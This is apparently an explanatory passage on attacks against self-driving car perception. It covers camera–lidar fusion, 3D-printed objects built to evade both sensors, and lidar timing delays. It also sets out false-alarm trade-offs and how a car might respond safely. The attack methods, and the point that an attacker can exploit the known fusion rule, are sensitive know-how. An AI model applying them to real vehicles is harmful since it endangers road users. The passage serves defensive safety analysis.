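Some lidars measure how strongly a surface reflects the laser, which can help find lane paint, but lidar mainly measures shape, and paint on a road or sign has almost none. Radar cannot show where a painted line is, but it can help the car avoid a collision after a lane error. Emergency braking with its own sensor sometimes did this in simulated drives over road patches. Camera-only cars such as Tesla's cannot check their cameras against lidar or radar.

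Sensor fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, and Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark results that support this. But the evidence is thin, because researchers had used systems with sensor fusion to test only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review. We therefore can't infer much about a car that also uses lidar from an attack's high success rate against a camera alone, or assume that the car is safe because it has lidar.

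An attacker can also design an object to fool both camera and lidar. Cao and colleagues did this with 3D-printed objects in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). An object's shape affects both its shading in the camera image and where laser pulses hit it, so an optimiser can adjust the shape to mislead both sensors. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI*, the printed objects evaded all the fusion-based detectors tested. The survey also describes a 2024 attack that used one object against camera, lidar and radar.

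These attacks show that two sensors can fail together, which a calculation based on independent errors would not account for. But they hide an obstacle that the attacker has made and placed on the road, and do not show that a small printed sticker can make an ordinary car disappear from lidar data.

Fusion software can also fail if its data arrive at different times. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded scene, a fusion detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 72 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in one second, so the camera and lidar data show quite different scenes.

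### False alarms and conflicting sensors

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles and each report an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25% of obstacles and reacts in about 2% of empty scenes. If it reacts only when both report one, it misses 9.75% of obstacles and reacts in 0.01% of empty scenes.

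The first rule makes it harder to hide an object but easier to fake one, and the second does the opposite. An attacker who knows which rule is in use can choose the easier goal.

False alarms also limit how strongly a car can react to a failed check. Suppose one drive in a million involves an attack, and a check detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one normal drive in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Researchers ran the experiments described here to test whether the attacks work, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often attacks happen on public roads.

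A car can reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a disagreement lasts, but it keeps moving while it waits. Ten frames at 20 frames a second take half a second, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 10 metres. A better first response may be to slow down gently while collecting more frames, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Braking at 2 metres per second squared for one second lowers the speed from 72 to about 65 km/h. If the obstacle is real, the car then needs about 23 metres instead of 29 for a hard stop on a dry road.

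When the camera disagrees with another sensor or the map, how strongly the car reacts should depend on which error would be worse. If lidar detects a solid object close ahead and the camera does not, the car should brake, because hitting a pedestrian the camera missed would be worse than stopping unnecessarily. If only the camera detects a distant vehicle, the car has time to slow down and check again. When the lane lines conflict with the map, hard braking in traffic may be more dangerous than briefly following the last reliable path at a lower speed.

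A driver-assistance system can also ask the driver to take over, but it should stabilise the car first because the driver may need 2.5 seconds to respond. A driverless car has to continue slowly or find a safe place to stop. It also needs a way to resume once other evidence resolves the conflict. Otherwise, anyone who can trigger the check with a poster can block a road with stopped cars.
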